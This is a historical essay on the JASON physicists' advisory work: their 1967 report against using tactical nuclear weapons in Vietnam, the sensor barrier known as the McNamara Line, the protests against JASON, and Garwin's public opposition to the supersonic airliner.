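On October 30, 2025, President Trump announced that he had ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The United States had last set off a nuclear explosion in September 1992. A few days after the announcement, Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that the tests then planned would involve no nuclear explosions, so they would be the kind of experiment the Jasons had endorsed in 1995.

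In February 2026 the State Department accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020, preparing tests of hundreds of tons, and using decoupling to hide them. China denied it, and the organization in Vienna said that its network had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear test at that time. The network could have missed a test, because a decoupled explosion of a few hundred tons could fall below what it reliably detects. If the accusation is true, the Jasons' analysis suggests that Chinese designers could have learned something about boosting from an explosion of about 500 tons, while one of 100 tons or less would have been much less useful for learning how a finished weapon performs.

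## The 1967 report against using nuclear weapons in Vietnam

In the summer of 1966, four Jasons studied whether small nuclear weapons would help the United States in the Vietnam War. They were the theoretical physicists Freeman Dyson and Steven Weinberg, the experimental physicist Courtenay Wright, and the chemist Robert Gomer. They had largely chosen the question themselves, whereas the Energy Department wrote the question for the 1995 study of nuclear testing. In their secret report, dated March 1967, they concluded that the weapons would not help.

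### Who chose the question

Dyson (2003), in *What is JASON?*, traced the study to an informal party, probably in the spring of 1966, where a senior officer with access to President Johnson suggested that the Americans could "toss in a nuke from time to time" so that the enemy would never know what to expect. Dyson could not tell whether he was joking. Weinberg remembered the Jasons hearing a rumor during the summer that someone in the Pentagon or the White House was pushing to use nuclear weapons. Gomer thought he himself had been the study's main instigator.

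Seymour Deitchman worked at IDA, which then hosted JASON, and helped the Jasons that summer. He gave the sponsor a larger part in the study's origin. In *An Insider's Account*, he recalled military planners saying that "a few nukes" would close the Mu Gia pass, where a road cut into a steep hillside carried many of North Vietnam's supplies into Laos. Ordinary bombs seldom hit the road, and the North Vietnamese quickly repaired any damage. Deitchman thought that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara or his aide John McNaughton might have raised the idea with JASON, but he was not sure.

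ARPA paid for the summer's work as a block, and the Jasons chose their topics and cleared them with the Pentagon. Deitchman knew of no topic the Pentagon had refused. Most of the evidence suggests that the authors wanted to do the study and that McNamara's office was happy to let them. Other Jasons spent the same summer on the bombing of North Vietnam and on a barrier of electronic sensors.

### Few suitable targets

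*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (Dyson, Gomer and colleagues, 1967) covers only "tactical" use, meaning strikes on military targets in the area of the ground fighting, with as few civilian casualties as practicable. It excludes attacks meant to destroy the economy of North Vietnam or China. The four scientists spent a combined three months on the study and called almost all their conclusions tentative.

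They first considered using nuclear weapons against enemy troops. In war games played for the Army, each nuclear strike had caused about 100 casualties, but those games simulated large battles with tanks and artillery. The North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, moved in small groups under forest cover and were harder to find than to kill. In one Army exercise, the crew of a plane flying at 180 knots made eight flights over infantry, guns, tanks and trucks and spotted none of them. The crew of a slower plane found 31 percent of its targets. Against troops in the open, canisters of small conventional bombs were also better value than nuclear weapons.

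Fixed targets suited nuclear weapons better than moving ones. "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" describes airfields as ideal targets and predicts that nuclear strikes would close the ten that North Vietnam could still use. Bridges were good targets too, although a new guided bomb with ordinary explosive might work almost as well against them. The Viet Cong's main base areas covered about 1,000 square miles each, so patrols would first have to locate the tunnels to within a few hundred feet. Destroying the tunnels would take many explosions at ground level, which could send fallout over Saigon or Cambodia.

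A few hundred larger weapons could block every mountain pass out of North Vietnam by knocking down the forest. But "a tree can only be blown down once", and the fallen trunks would then shelter the people clearing them. The report used a guess that one worker could clear ten feet of trail a day, because one foot seemed too little and 100 feet too much. At that rate, 50,000 workers would clear about 95 miles a day and could reopen a substantial fraction of the trails in a month or two.

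The authors also calculated whether a strip of radioactive fallout could stop people from walking south. With perfectly even fallout on flat ground, a walker crossing the strip would receive roughly this dose, in rem, the unit then in use:

dose = 60,000 × Y / (L × V × T^1.2)

Y is the fission yield in megatons, L the width of the front in miles, V the walking speed in miles per hour, and T the number of days since the explosion. The depth of the strip does not affect the dose, because a deeper strip takes longer to cross but spreads the same fallout more thinly. Two weeks after the explosion, a person crossing the strip at 3 miles per hour would receive a dose of about 800 × Y/L.

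A person could take 40 rem twice without noticeable effects, so a radioactive barrier had to deliver at least that much, and soldiers could still cross it at that dose. Maintaining it required one megaton for every 20 miles of front, renewed every two weeks. A 100-mile front would need 5 megatons each time, or 130 megatons a year. With a typical wind, civilians living 200 miles downwind would receive about 30 rem every two weeks. If the wind blew toward them half the time, they would receive about 400 rem in a year, which the report described as a lethal threat.

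### Three thousand weapons a year

Nuclear weapons could also replace ordinary bombs in Rolling Thunder, the air campaign against North Vietnam's roads, railways, bridges and vehicles. The RAND Corporation had estimated that one nuclear weapon did the work of about 12 ordinary attack flights. American pilots flew about 28,600 such flights in the year from March 1965, equivalent to about 2,400 nuclear weapons. Allowing for a 37-day pause in the bombing that year raises the figure to about 2,700, and the report gave 3,000 a year as a reasonable guess. At the peak in mid-1967, the United States had about 3,200 nuclear weapons on shore in the whole Pacific region, so one year of such a campaign would have used nearly all of them, and the Viet Cong could still have moved supplies by porter and bicycle.

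RAND's war games had made nuclear weapons seem far more effective. In one, 208 weapons killed 140,000 invading troops in 30 days. Dyson and colleagues thought such results were about ten times too high, because RAND's players had marched 310,000 men through the mountain passes within a few days and had not let the troops adapt. In a longer war, they argued, the enemy would scatter into the forest, each new strike would achieve less, and the fighting would end in stalemate.

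"Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" made one large exception to its case against using nuclear weapons. If a Chinese army too big to live off the land invaded in the conventional way, nuclear strikes on its supply lines could be decisive. The scientists thought a slower advance in small groups was more likely, and they expected nuclear weapons to do little against it.

### American bases as targets

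The second half of the argument considered an enemy nuclear attack on American forces in South Vietnam. These forces depended on 14 large bases, which contained about 70 areas packed with troops, aircraft, fuel and stores. A coordinated attack with about 100 weapons of 10 kilotons, fired from around the edges of the bases, would leave American fighting power "essentially annihilated". The report raised the number needed to 150 to allow for weapons that failed or that the Americans captured. Even three explosions at troop barracks might kill 5,000 Americans, as many as were then dying in the war each year.

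The report describes how nuclear weapons might reach the guerrillas. Porters could carry dismantled mortars and 250-pound nuclear shells down the Ho Chi Minh trail over several months, or a submarine crew could land a few on the coast. At An Khe, a base with many helicopters, guerrillas might steal two American trucks, hide a bomb in one, park it near the helicopters with a five-minute timer, and escape in the other.

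Defending the bases would be difficult. Splitting a base into ten smaller ones with the same total area would triple the perimeter that troops had to guard. Blast shelters would protect much of the force for about a tenth of what the bases had cost, but building them would take time and show the enemy what the Americans expected.

A sustained nuclear attack on American bases would have depended on the Soviet Union being willing to supply the weapons, since China had only enough for sporadic attacks. The report suggested that Moscow might feel it had to respond to American use of nuclear weapons, to keep its standing among communist countries and show that its threats were credible. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald finds this unlikely because the Soviets controlled their warheads so tightly (Tannenwald 2003, in *Nuclear Weapons & the Vietnam War*). The report gave good evidence that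 the bases were vulnerable, but it could not estimate how likely an attack was.

### Political consequences

Dyson and his colleagues had wanted to avoid political judgments, but they ended with several. They argued that if guerrillas in Vietnam used nuclear weapons successfully, insurgents elsewhere would try to get them. They calculated that India's planned power reactors alone would produce enough plutonium for about 500 bombs in ten years, and listed places where a few weapons could do great harm, such as the locks of the Panama Canal.

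They also expected a first American nuclear strike to weaken the general reluctance to use such weapons, turn most of Asia against the United States, and perhaps lead Japan to abandon its treaty obligations. They thought a wider war could follow but did not try to estimate how likely it was. They concluded that the political effects would be "uniformly bad and could be catastrophic".

### Why the authors left out ethics

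All four authors opposed using the weapons on moral grounds but did not say so in their report. In *What is JASON?*, Weinberg explained that raising ethical issues would have made readers doubt that the analysis was impartial, and that those readers would have thought themselves just as able as the authors to judge the ethics. Gomer said in the same source that the purpose was to show that using nuclear weapons would be "immoral folly", but that the authors knew such arguments would "cut little ice" with the people in power.

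Weinberg maintained that the analysis was honest, but admitted that its conclusions were "pretty much what we expected from the beginning". He said he would not have helped to write the report if he had expected different conclusions, because of the ethical objections that it left out.

Readers can check most of the report's reasoning without knowing its authors' motives. The report stated its assumptions, identified its guesses, and used RAND's figures for the number of weapons. It also included findings that weakened its case against using nuclear weapons, such as the vulnerability of airfields and of a large Chinese army to nuclear attack. Some officers who did not share the authors' moral objections had reached similar conclusions. According to Tannenwald, General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed using nuclear weapons to cut supply lines but thought they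 would be necessary in a major war with China.

One objection to the report is that its authors would only ever have given the Pentagon one answer. If the early calculations had favored nuclear weapons, Weinberg at least would have dropped out, and there might have been no report. The conclusion is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been if the authors had been willing to publish either result. Their expectations could also have affected their guesses. For example, if a worker could clear only one foot of trail a day, reopening the trails would take 10 to 20 months instead of one or two. The authors themselves thought blocking the trails could be decisive if the United States was sure of ending the war within a year.

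Most of the report seems technically sound. Its arguments about scattered troops and fallout hold under a wide range of assumptions. Its estimates for the trails and for Soviet help are weaker, and an independent critic should have examined them. The other Jasons heard a briefing at the end of the summer, but secrecy kept the report from almost everyone else. Officials who read it could not have known that at least one author had made his participation depend on its conclusion.

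### Did the report change anything?

Deitchman believed that the report had an effect. He recalled that the Jasons briefed McNaughton in late August 1966 and met McNamara around September 1. When he returned to a Pentagon job that fall, he no longer heard talk of using nuclear weapons in Vietnam, and he inferred that McNamara had stopped it. Gordon MacDonald, a Jason who was also a senior executive at IDA, said in an interview in the 1990s that the report had a major effect on both Johnson and McNamara and was central to the quarrel with the Joint Chiefs that led to McNamara's resignation.

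No document supports either account. Deitchman warned that his memory might be wrong after nearly 40 years. He could not remember anyone discussing nuclear weapons at the meeting with McNamara, who mostly asked about the sensor barrier. Harold Lewis, who chaired JASON at the time, remembered only a lunch and said the nuclear study was no big deal. Dyson recalled no official reaction, and Weinberg never learned whether the report had any effect. McNamara told Tannenwald that he did not remember the study or a briefing on it, and that he and McNaughton had not needed one because they were already totally opposed to nuclear weapons. His recollection is hard to reconcile with MacDonald's version. Tannenwald attributes McNamara's resignation largely to his loss of faith in the war.

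Other evidence supports McNamara on this point. He had privately advised Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and Johnson's advisers said he had decided by 1964 not to do so, except perhaps against an overwhelming Soviet attack in Europe. In October 1964, George Ball, the undersecretary of state, wrote a long memorandum on the political damage that using even one nuclear weapon would do. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a RAND physicist who favored low-yield weapons, described some hypothetical designs to State Department planners. They rejected even a giant cannon that would use nuclear explosions inside the United States to fire conventional warheads at a distant battlefield.

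Historians have since found more nuclear planning than the four Jasons who wrote the report knew about. Dyson said in 2003 that he had seen no evidence of operational plans, only war games. Declassified military histories show that the Pacific Command had plans with nuclear options, mainly for a war in which China intervened, and that American aircraft carriers in the region carried nuclear weapons. The four had clearances and access to secret studies, but apparently not to the plans, from which they could have learned which uses the military was considering. As a result, they spent much of their effort on guerrillas and supply trails, while the commanders' main scenario was a large war with China.

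Officials continued to discuss using nuclear weapons after 1966. In May 1967, two months after the date on the report, the Joint Chiefs told McNamara that a wider war might require nuclear weapons in southern China. Early in 1968, when North Vietnamese troops surrounded 6,000 Marines at Khe Sanh, Wheeler asked the Pacific commander to look into nuclear options. Johnson did not want to face that decision and repeatedly asked his generals to confirm that they could hold the base without nuclear weapons. According to 19FortyFive, an online defense magazine, the military began planning to ship nuclear weapons to the theater without Johnson's knowledge. President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger later explored nuclear options more actively, but never came close to using nuclear weapons.

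Tannenwald suggests that McNamara and McNaughton might have welcomed a study showing how bad an idea it would be to use nuclear weapons. McNamara agreed that the report could have been useful, though he had not needed persuading. It may have helped him silence casual talk of nuclear weapons in the Pentagon for a while. There is no good evidence that it changed his mind or Johnson's.

### A secret report with a public title

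The Pentagon kept the text secret until December 2002, when it released most of it to the Nautilus Institute, a California research group that had requested it in 1998. But the titles of JASON reports were not secret, and this title sounded like a plan for nuclear war. Weinberg (2003), in *Making the Case Against Calamity*, recalled that someone wrote "Steven Weinberg, war criminal" in front of the house in Berkeley where he had been living. A Columbia student who had planned to work with Gomer announced that he could not work with anyone who had taken part in such a study. For 35 years, the authors could not tell their critics that they had advised against using the weapons.

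## The electronic barrier in Vietnam and the protests against JASON

In the summer when four Jasons were studying nuclear weapons for Vietnam, a larger group of their colleagues designed a barrier of mines, sensors and air strikes across the routes that carried soldiers and supplies from North Vietnam to the South. Goldberger and others in JASON thought that the American bombing of North Vietnam had failed, and they hoped the barrier would replace it. The Pentagon built part of the barrier but kept bombing. The public learned of JASON's role in 1971, and protesters then occupied a physics building in New York and broke up Jasons' lectures in Europe.

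### The 1966 study of the bombing

American planes had been bombing North Vietnam for about a year when two groups of scientists offered McNamara their help. Deitchman recalled that the Jasons were troubled by the seemingly endless bombing and wanted to help the country find a way out. The other group came from Harvard and MIT, and Goldberger called it the "Charles River Gang". It included the physicist Jerrold Zacharias, the economist Carl Kaysen, and George Kistiakowsky and Jerome Wiesner, who had been science advisers to Eisenhower and Kennedy.

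Kaysen had proposed an electronic barrier to McNamara in December 1965, and Goldberger credited the original idea to Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor. The Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that it would take too many troops. In April 1966 McNamara asked the scientists to examine "a fence across the infiltration trails", along with warning systems, night vision, defoliation and weapons for closing off an area. His request already included much of what they eventually proposed. It is recorded in the Pentagon's secret history of the war, which *Science Against the People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972), a pamphlet by antiwar scientists in Berkeley, quotes at length.

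In June, 47 scientists met at a girls' school in Wellesley, Massachusetts, where officials from the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House briefed them. The scientists then divided the work, and participants disagree about who did what. Goldberger said that the "true Jason group" went to Santa Barbara to work on the barrier, and that people were wrong to credit JASON with the whole effort. Freeman Dyson instead attributed the barrier to a separate group he called JASON East. At least a dozen of the 15 people listed on the barrier report's title page were Jasons, which supports Goldberger's account. It is less clear who studied the bombing. Goldberger implied that the Cambridge scientists did, but Donald Glaser, a Jason who had won the Nobel Prize in physics, said that he had worked on it too.

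The scientists found that, as of July 1966, the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry to destroy. Its transport system was primitive but flexible, and most of its weapons came from abroad. The scientists also rejected the idea that enough damage would break the government's will to fight, because nobody could measure how the damage affected it. Deitchman contributed a short paper on the ground war. He argued that the North Vietnamese and the Viet Cong started most of the fighting and could therefore limit their losses to what new recruits would replace.

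According to the Pentagon's historians, the study had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara. This was probably due partly to timing, since the scientists briefed him at about the time it was becoming clear that the bombing of North Vietnam's petroleum stores had failed. The Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *Bombing As a Policy Tool in Vietnam* (1972), a staff study, describes how American planes began attacking the stores on June 29, 1966, and within a month had reportedly destroyed 70 percent of the country's bulk storage capacity. By September the CIA and the Pentagon's own intelligence agency agreed that the attacks had failed, because the North Vietnamese had dispersed their fuel in drums.

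Other officials were harder to persuade. McNaughton complained that the data on enemy losses were too poor to show whether he had a winning strategy, and Deitchman had the impression that McNaughton blamed the study for this rather than the strategy. A second JASON study in 1967 found that the flow of men and supplies had greatly increased since the bombing began. Goldberger thought that this conclusion had been obvious from the start, but that the military would not give up the bombing if it contributed even 1 or 2 percent to the war effort.

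### How the barrier would work

Deitchman and five Jasons devised the basic scheme in one afternoon at the girls' school. Over the summer, the group in Santa Barbara tried to find out how the Ho Chi Minh trail worked. The service chiefs, the CIA, the ambassador to Laos and officers who had served in the area briefed them, but these sources contradicted one another on basic points, such as whether trucks drove with their lights on and whether supplies arrived by sea. Although the Jasons' clearances gave them access to everything the government knew, they still lacked information they needed.

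Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues (1966), in *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier*, wanted a system that could start working within about a year, so they designed it around equipment that already existed or soon would. For planning, they assumed that 7,000 soldiers a month and 180 tons of supplies a day were moving south.

One part of the barrier would stop people on foot. It would cover a strip about 100 kilometers long and 20 wide, running along the southern edge of the demilitarized zone between North and South Vietnam and on into Laos. Aircraft would scatter small mines, called Gravel, over valleys where the North Vietnamese might open new trails. Among them would be "button bomblets", the size of an aspirin, which made a loud noise when someone stepped on them but did not injure a foot in a shoe. The planned density was 100,000 bomblets per square kilometer, or one for every ten square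 meters. The designers put the chance of crossing the field without setting one off at:

P = e^(−3) ≈ 0.05

If a walker would step on three bomblets on average, the usual formula for random events puts the chance of stepping on none at e^(−3), or about 5 percent.

Microphones would pick up the noise. The Navy already had a floating device that picked up the sounds of submarines and radioed them to aircraft. The designers replaced its underwater microphone with an ordinary one and hung the device in the treetops by its parachute. Its battery lasted two weeks, and they estimated that it could detect a truck from 2,000 feet and a button bomblet from 200 feet.

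The designers assumed that soldiers could clear mines from the two main trails already in use, so these needed a different method:

1. Aircraft drop 100 sensors along a 20-kilometer stretch of trail, in 17 rows that are 1.2 kilometers apart.
2. A patrol plane listens to them day and night. When a platoon of 40 to 50 men sets off noises, the crew can place it within an area of about half a square kilometer.
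3. The patrol plane drops more mines around the platoon to keep it from moving and calls in strike aircraft.
4. The strike aircraft cover the whole area with cluster bombs, which scatter many small explosives, because nobody knows exactly where the men are.
5. Aircraft sow the area with fresh mines.

At 7,000 soldiers a month, this would mean about six strikes a day. The designers aimed to kill about 30 percent of the people in each detected group, assuming that North Vietnam would not keep sending men if losses were that high.

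The second part of the barrier, in Laos, would stop trucks. Aircraft would place sensors every mile or so along the roads in an area of about 100 by 40 kilometers, and strike aircraft would bomb any convoy the sensors detected. Reconnaissance planes would photograph the whole region every few days to look for new roads.

Each month, the complete system would use 20 million Gravel mines, 10,000 cluster bombs, 1,600 sensors and possibly 25 million button bomblets. It would cost about $800 million a year, not counting aircraft and factories. Most of the money would go on the mines and cluster bombs.

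Deitchman and colleagues expected the North Vietnamese to counter the barrier by sweeping the mines, building shelters, deceiving the sensors, luring aircraft into ambushes and bringing in more antiaircraft guns. If these measures failed, the North Vietnamese could send supplies by sea or through Cambodia. Deitchman and colleagues feared that the first version might work for only a few months, and recommended installing it only as the start of a constantly improving system. Deitchman recalled that they told McNamara the barrier had about one chance in twenty of success.

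### What the Pentagon built

McNamara liked the barrier enough to accept those odds. The scientists briefed him on August 30, and a week later he flew to Zacharias's house on Cape Cod to discuss the likely countermeasures. On September 15 he ordered the military to go ahead, without waiting for the Joint Chiefs to finish their review. The chiefs feared that the money would come out of their existing programs, and the admiral commanding the Pacific forces called the plan impractical. That fall, *Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* put the cost at about $1 billion and the troops needed at 10,000 to 20,000. Later estimates were $1.5 billion to build the barrier and $740 million a year to run it.

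The project, which newspapers called the McNamara Line, had a ground section and an air section. On the ground, Marines bulldozed a strip 600 meters wide and 11 kilometers long near the coast and built fortified bases along it. The designers had mentioned this conventional barrier only as a possible supplement. A separate group had studied a physical fence that summer and concluded that it was a poor choice because of the terrain, the likely ambushes and the need for more American troops. Work on the ground section stopped in October 1968.

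The barrier's air section, which targeted trucks and was later named Igloo White, began operating in late 1967. Brown and colleagues pieced together how it worked from congressional hearings and the trade press. Jets dropped acoustic sensors, along with seismic sensors that detected ground vibrations and had antennas disguised as plants. A plane circling overhead, often unpiloted in later versions, relayed the signals to a center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand. IBM computers there turned the signals into summaries and map displays, and helped assign targets and weapons to particular aircraft. Pilots then bombed positions they usually could not see.

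The section of the barrier that was to use aircraft against people on foot never went into service as designed. The military instead sent its sensors to Khe Sanh during the siege there in early 1968. The officer in charge of the artillery had visited the Jasons in Santa Barbara in 1966, and according to Deitchman he knew exactly how to use the sensors to find enemy positions. Deitchman thought the sensors did much to end the siege. He was not a neutral witness, because he had helped design them and had carried McNamara's messages about them to the American commander in Vietnam, but he could point to a specific use.

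Claims for the system as a whole were less careful. John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research and engineering, told the Senate in May 1969 that no enemy had ever come through a sensor field successfully. That year Defense Secretary Melvin Laird told Congress that the barrier had not met its goals despite its high cost. McNamara wrote in his memoirs that it had reduced infiltration somewhat. The Pentagon's official history, written decades later, treats its effect as an open question, although the sensors along the truck routes seem to have detected traffic fairly well. Many of the special munitions failed or did little. In the spring of 1972 North Vietnam attacked inside South Vietnam with tanks and other heavy equipment, which suggests that a great deal had got through.

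The designers had foreseen that success would be hard to measure. Pilots had destroyed about 1,400 trucks in one operation by August 1966, and large-scale truck traffic in southern Laos had stopped that summer. But Deitchman and colleagues pointed out that the rainy season had also just begun.

### A substitute that became an addition

Goldberger told his interviewers from Berkeley that by 1966 he considered the American role in the war completely immoral. He saw the barrier as a serious attempt to end the war. He reasoned that if mines and sensors in nearly empty country could succeed where bombing had failed, far fewer civilians would die. The United States might then pull back its troops, and the war might shrink until newspapers reported it on page 34. Panofsky also described the barrier as an attempt to reduce the violence, and wrote that the Air Force diverted the instruments to Khe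 Sanh and the continuing bombing campaign.

The written report suggests this hope was optimistic even in 1966. It predicted that the barrier would reduce casualties and the risk of a wider war, but said it "would not necessarily replace current efforts" against infiltration and supply and would most likely be added to them. The Air Force was already planning along those lines. Between September and November 1966, its staff worked with the other services on Combat Beaver, an air plan to support the barrier, according to a history by the USAF Historical Division Liaison Office. Bombing of the North continued into 1968.

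A sponsor can repurpose a design much more easily than a negative finding, which it can only accept or ignore. The Pentagon could build one part of the barrier, leave out another, send the sensors to a besieged base, and go on bombing. The scientists had given McNamara their criticism of the bombing and their design in the same report, but he did not have to act on both. They could not appeal to anyone else, because the only other people with copies were the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and Johnson's national security adviser.

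Some Jasons stopped helping. Glaser took no part in JASON's work after 1966. "I now think it was a con job," he told the Berkeley group, because the government had used the scientists for technical work without listening to them. But other Jasons helped to extend the system. Richard Garwin and Henry Kendall went to Vietnam in February 1968, apparently to advise on the sensors. In 1970, having shown that the technology worked, the Pentagon planned to close the office that ran the program. General John Deane, who had just taken over the office, told Congress that members of the office's scientific advisory committee had persuaded Foster to keep it open. Its new mission was to develop sensors for use anywhere in the world. The six committee members Deane named included Deitchman and three Jasons: Garwin, David Caldwell and Harold Lewis, who was still JASON's chairman.

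The advisers lost control of the barrier's purpose early on, but this only partly explains what followed. By 1970 some of them wanted the Pentagon to use the technology more widely, and they had enough influence to make that happen.

### Exposure and protest

Few people outside the government had heard of JASON in the 1960s. Students at Princeton protested in 1967 against IDA, which had a research center there. In 1970 an antiwar student group published secret minutes of a 1967 JASON seminar on fighting insurgents in Thailand. The minutes record the physicist Murray Gell-Mann asking what effect more police, or "ear cutting", would have on villagers' attitudes. The Pentagon Papers, the Pentagon's history of the war, reached the newspapers in June 1971 and contained long extracts from the barrier report.

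Protests peaked the next year, as the United States stepped up its bombing again. On April 24, 1972, professors from about 20 New York-area colleges joined students and other activists in a four-day occupation of Columbia University's physics building. Five members of the physics faculty were Jasons, and protesters also picketed some of their homes. According to Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972), a statement by the faculty and student group behind the occupation, the occupiers wanted to appeal to the Jasons' consciences. They did not ask the university to fire anyone.

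In June, young French scientists drove Gell-Mann out of the Collège de France, where he had come to lecture on particle physics. When they asked him about JASON, he said, "I am not free to answer." At a summer school in Corsica, students told Sidney Drell to denounce American war crimes before he lectured. He offered to discuss JASON after his first lecture, but they refused. He asked everyone who wanted him to begin to stand up. Only about five did, and the director closed the school. In September, 300 people at a conference in Trieste denounced five Jasons as war criminals. One of the five, Steven Weinberg, had written a report against using nuclear weapons, but he could not tell the protesters about it because it was secret.

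Most American physicists did not join the protests. At a summer school in Italy, almost all of the about 60 participants signed a statement condemning scientists who worked on the war. When organizers took the same statement to a physics conference in the United States, 21 of more than 700 people signed, most of them European.

The pamphlet from Berkeley appeared in December. The physicist Charles Schwartz, who helped write it, had worked on arms control as a junior member of JASON's 1962 summer study, and JASON had not invited him back, according to Aaserud (1987), in *Charles Schwartz*. Schwartz and his colleagues interviewed several Jasons and sent them drafts to correct. Glaser and Goldberger cooperated, so their statements are probably close to what they meant. Kenneth Watson and Charles Townes replied that the summaries misrepresented them and refused permission for publication. The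 group printed the summaries anyway, together with the letters of complaint.

Lewis would not help Schwartz update his list of members, because anonymous callers had threatened to kill one physicist's children. Someone also burned down the garage of Gordon MacDonald, who had worked on the barrier. Schwartz and his co-author Martin Brown replied that their group did not advocate threats, but that it was absurd to compare phone calls with the killing in Asia. This was a poor answer to Lewis, who had objected to publishing names and had not made that comparison.

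### The argument over complicity

Brown and colleagues accepted that many of the Jasons opposed the war, and that some had said so in public, but argued that they were still useful to the Pentagon because they were good scientists and respected professors, who brought skill and respectability to whatever they worked on. The Jasons had also criticized only methods. They had told McNamara to stop bombing the North because it was not working, without addressing whether it was right. According to the pamphlet, a liberal scientist who stayed on because the military did good elsewhere was like someone who joined in a police beating on the grounds that other officers were helping old ladies across the street.

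The pamphlet also criticized the way Jasons justified themselves. Several had said that each member had to consult his own conscience. The pamphlet replied that judging by conscience requires hearing from the people a decision affects, and that secrecy made this impossible. It called for the Jasons to answer to other scientists, their universities and the public.

Drell gave the main reply when Schwartz and others questioned him in Berkeley in October 1972. He said that the country needed critics both inside and outside the government. Goldberger similarly argued that the country had to have a military, and that someone with technical knowledge and no stake in the outcome should be there to oppose its absurd proposals. If the ablest scientists left, he argued, less capable ones would do the work. Goldberger and others also pointed to the Jasons who had publicly opposed the government's missile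 defense plans, and whose credibility came partly from their inside knowledge. One of them was Garwin, whom the White House reappointed to its science advisory committee even after he had published his criticisms. JASON's critics concluded that the government tolerated his dissent because it valued his secret work so highly.

The barrier casts doubt on the claim that others would have done the work anyway. Henry Foley and Malvin Ruderman, two of the Columbia Jasons, argued in the student newspaper that military research would continue without them. That may be true of most weapons, but the generals did not want the barrier. The Joint Chiefs had already turned down an earlier version, and McNamara needed respected scientists to tell him that one was feasible within a year. Without them he might have dropped it, or built only the ground section. In their reply to Foley and Ruderman, the New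 York protesters argued that the Pentagon's dependence on academic scientists gave those scientists power, if enough of them refused together. The 21 signatures suggest that this was unlikely in 1972.

The study of the bombing is better evidence for Drell. Many outsiders said the bombing was failing, but officials could reply that these critics had not seen the intelligence. McNamara listened to the 1966 group, which had seen it, but he did not end the bombing. When the Berkeley group asked Goldberger why JASON had failed to stop a new type of nuclear missile, he called its influence "a one percent effect." If that is about right, staying inside is worthwhile for a scientist who mainly reviews other people's proposals and sometimes stops a bad one. Designing weapons for a war the scientist opposes, in the hope of influencing how the government fights it, is much harder to justify.

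### Departures and a new host

JASON survived the protests without a mass resignation. Glaser stayed on the membership list because he wanted to keep his security clearance in case he returned to government work. Goldberger, whose last full summer study was in 1967, became an adviser to the steering committee. The Berkeley group heard privately that the physicists James Bjorken, Richard Blankenbecler and Edwin Salpeter had left, but did not learn why. Blankenbecler had worked on the barrier.

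In the early 1970s JASON also left IDA for the Stanford Research Institute, later called SRI International. Panofsky mentions the move but doesn't explain it. The protests may have contributed, since IDA had been a target for years and got 90 percent of its government income from the Pentagon. But the move did little to meet the critics' demands, because ARPA remained the main sponsor and most of the work stayed secret.

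## Cleared scientists who argued in public: the supersonic airliner and laser weapons

When Drell defended JASON in 1972, he said the country needed critics both inside and outside the government. Richard Garwin was already trying to be both. *Richard Garwin* (Aaserud, 1986) records Garwin's memories of his two main advisory posts, on JASON and on the President's Science Advisory Committee. The president appointed the committee's members, who advised the White House in confidence. In 1970 Garwin testified to Congress against a supersonic airliner that the president wanted to build. In 1987 a panel of physicists studied secret research on laser weapons and published a report about it. Two years later the Jasons reviewed another missile defense weapon, but they reported privately to the Pentagon office developing it.

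### The supersonic airliner

President Kennedy committed the government to a supersonic airliner in 1963, largely because Britain and France were developing Concorde. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people hear as a loud boom across a strip of ground tens of miles wide along the route. Kennedy's proposal limited the pressure of the boom to 2 pounds per square foot while the plane accelerated and 1.5 while it cruised. The plane was to weigh 350,000 pounds and make no more noise at airports than existing jets.

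*The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel's book *Advice and Dissent* (1974), describes how officials abandoned these limits. Boeing's first design proved too heavy, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) settled for a 750,000-pound plane. Its boom would reach 3.5 pounds per square foot during acceleration, although Kennedy's proposal had compared a boom of 2.5 pounds to thunder or an explosion at close range. In 1964, the FAA had tested much weaker booms over Oklahoma City eight times a day for five months. More than 15,000 people complained, and 27 percent of those polled did not feel they could learn to live with the noise.

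President Nixon ordered two reviews when he took office in 1969. A committee of senior officials reported serious doubts about the plane's economics and found that a very high percentage of the people affected by the sonic boom would consider it intolerable. Garwin led the other review, by a panel of outside experts, which recommended that the government cancel the development contracts and stop supporting the prototype. Nixon had both reports by the spring. In September he decided to go ahead anyway, saying he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport.

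The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Garwin's report stayed secret, but Representative Henry Reuss obtained the officials' papers that fall. Congress nevertheless approved the money by about the same large margin as before.

### Garwin's testimony

Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, mentioned the Garwin report in public, and several congressional committees then invited Garwin to testify. Garwin later said that he kept the report and his advice to the president confidential but felt free to discuss the airliner using public information. He was a part-time adviser with a job at IBM, so he did not have a full-time official's duty to defend the president's decision.

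He told Congress that each time Boeing missed a requirement of its contract, the FAA had written an easier one. His most quoted remark was that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets. The new plane would produce 125 decibels on the scale used for aircraft, and the limit for ordinary jets was 108. Since every 10 decibels multiplies the sound energy by 10, the comparison is:

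10^((125 − 108)/10) = 10^1.7 ≈ 50

Anyone could have worked this out from the two published noise levels, but few critics could say they had reviewed the project for the president.

DuBridge instead sided with the president. In March 1969 he wrote that it seemed best to avoid the plane's environmental problems, but in April 1970 he told Senator William Proxmire that he now shared the president's faith that American industry would solve them. He later told a congressman "I am a soldier" to explain his choice.

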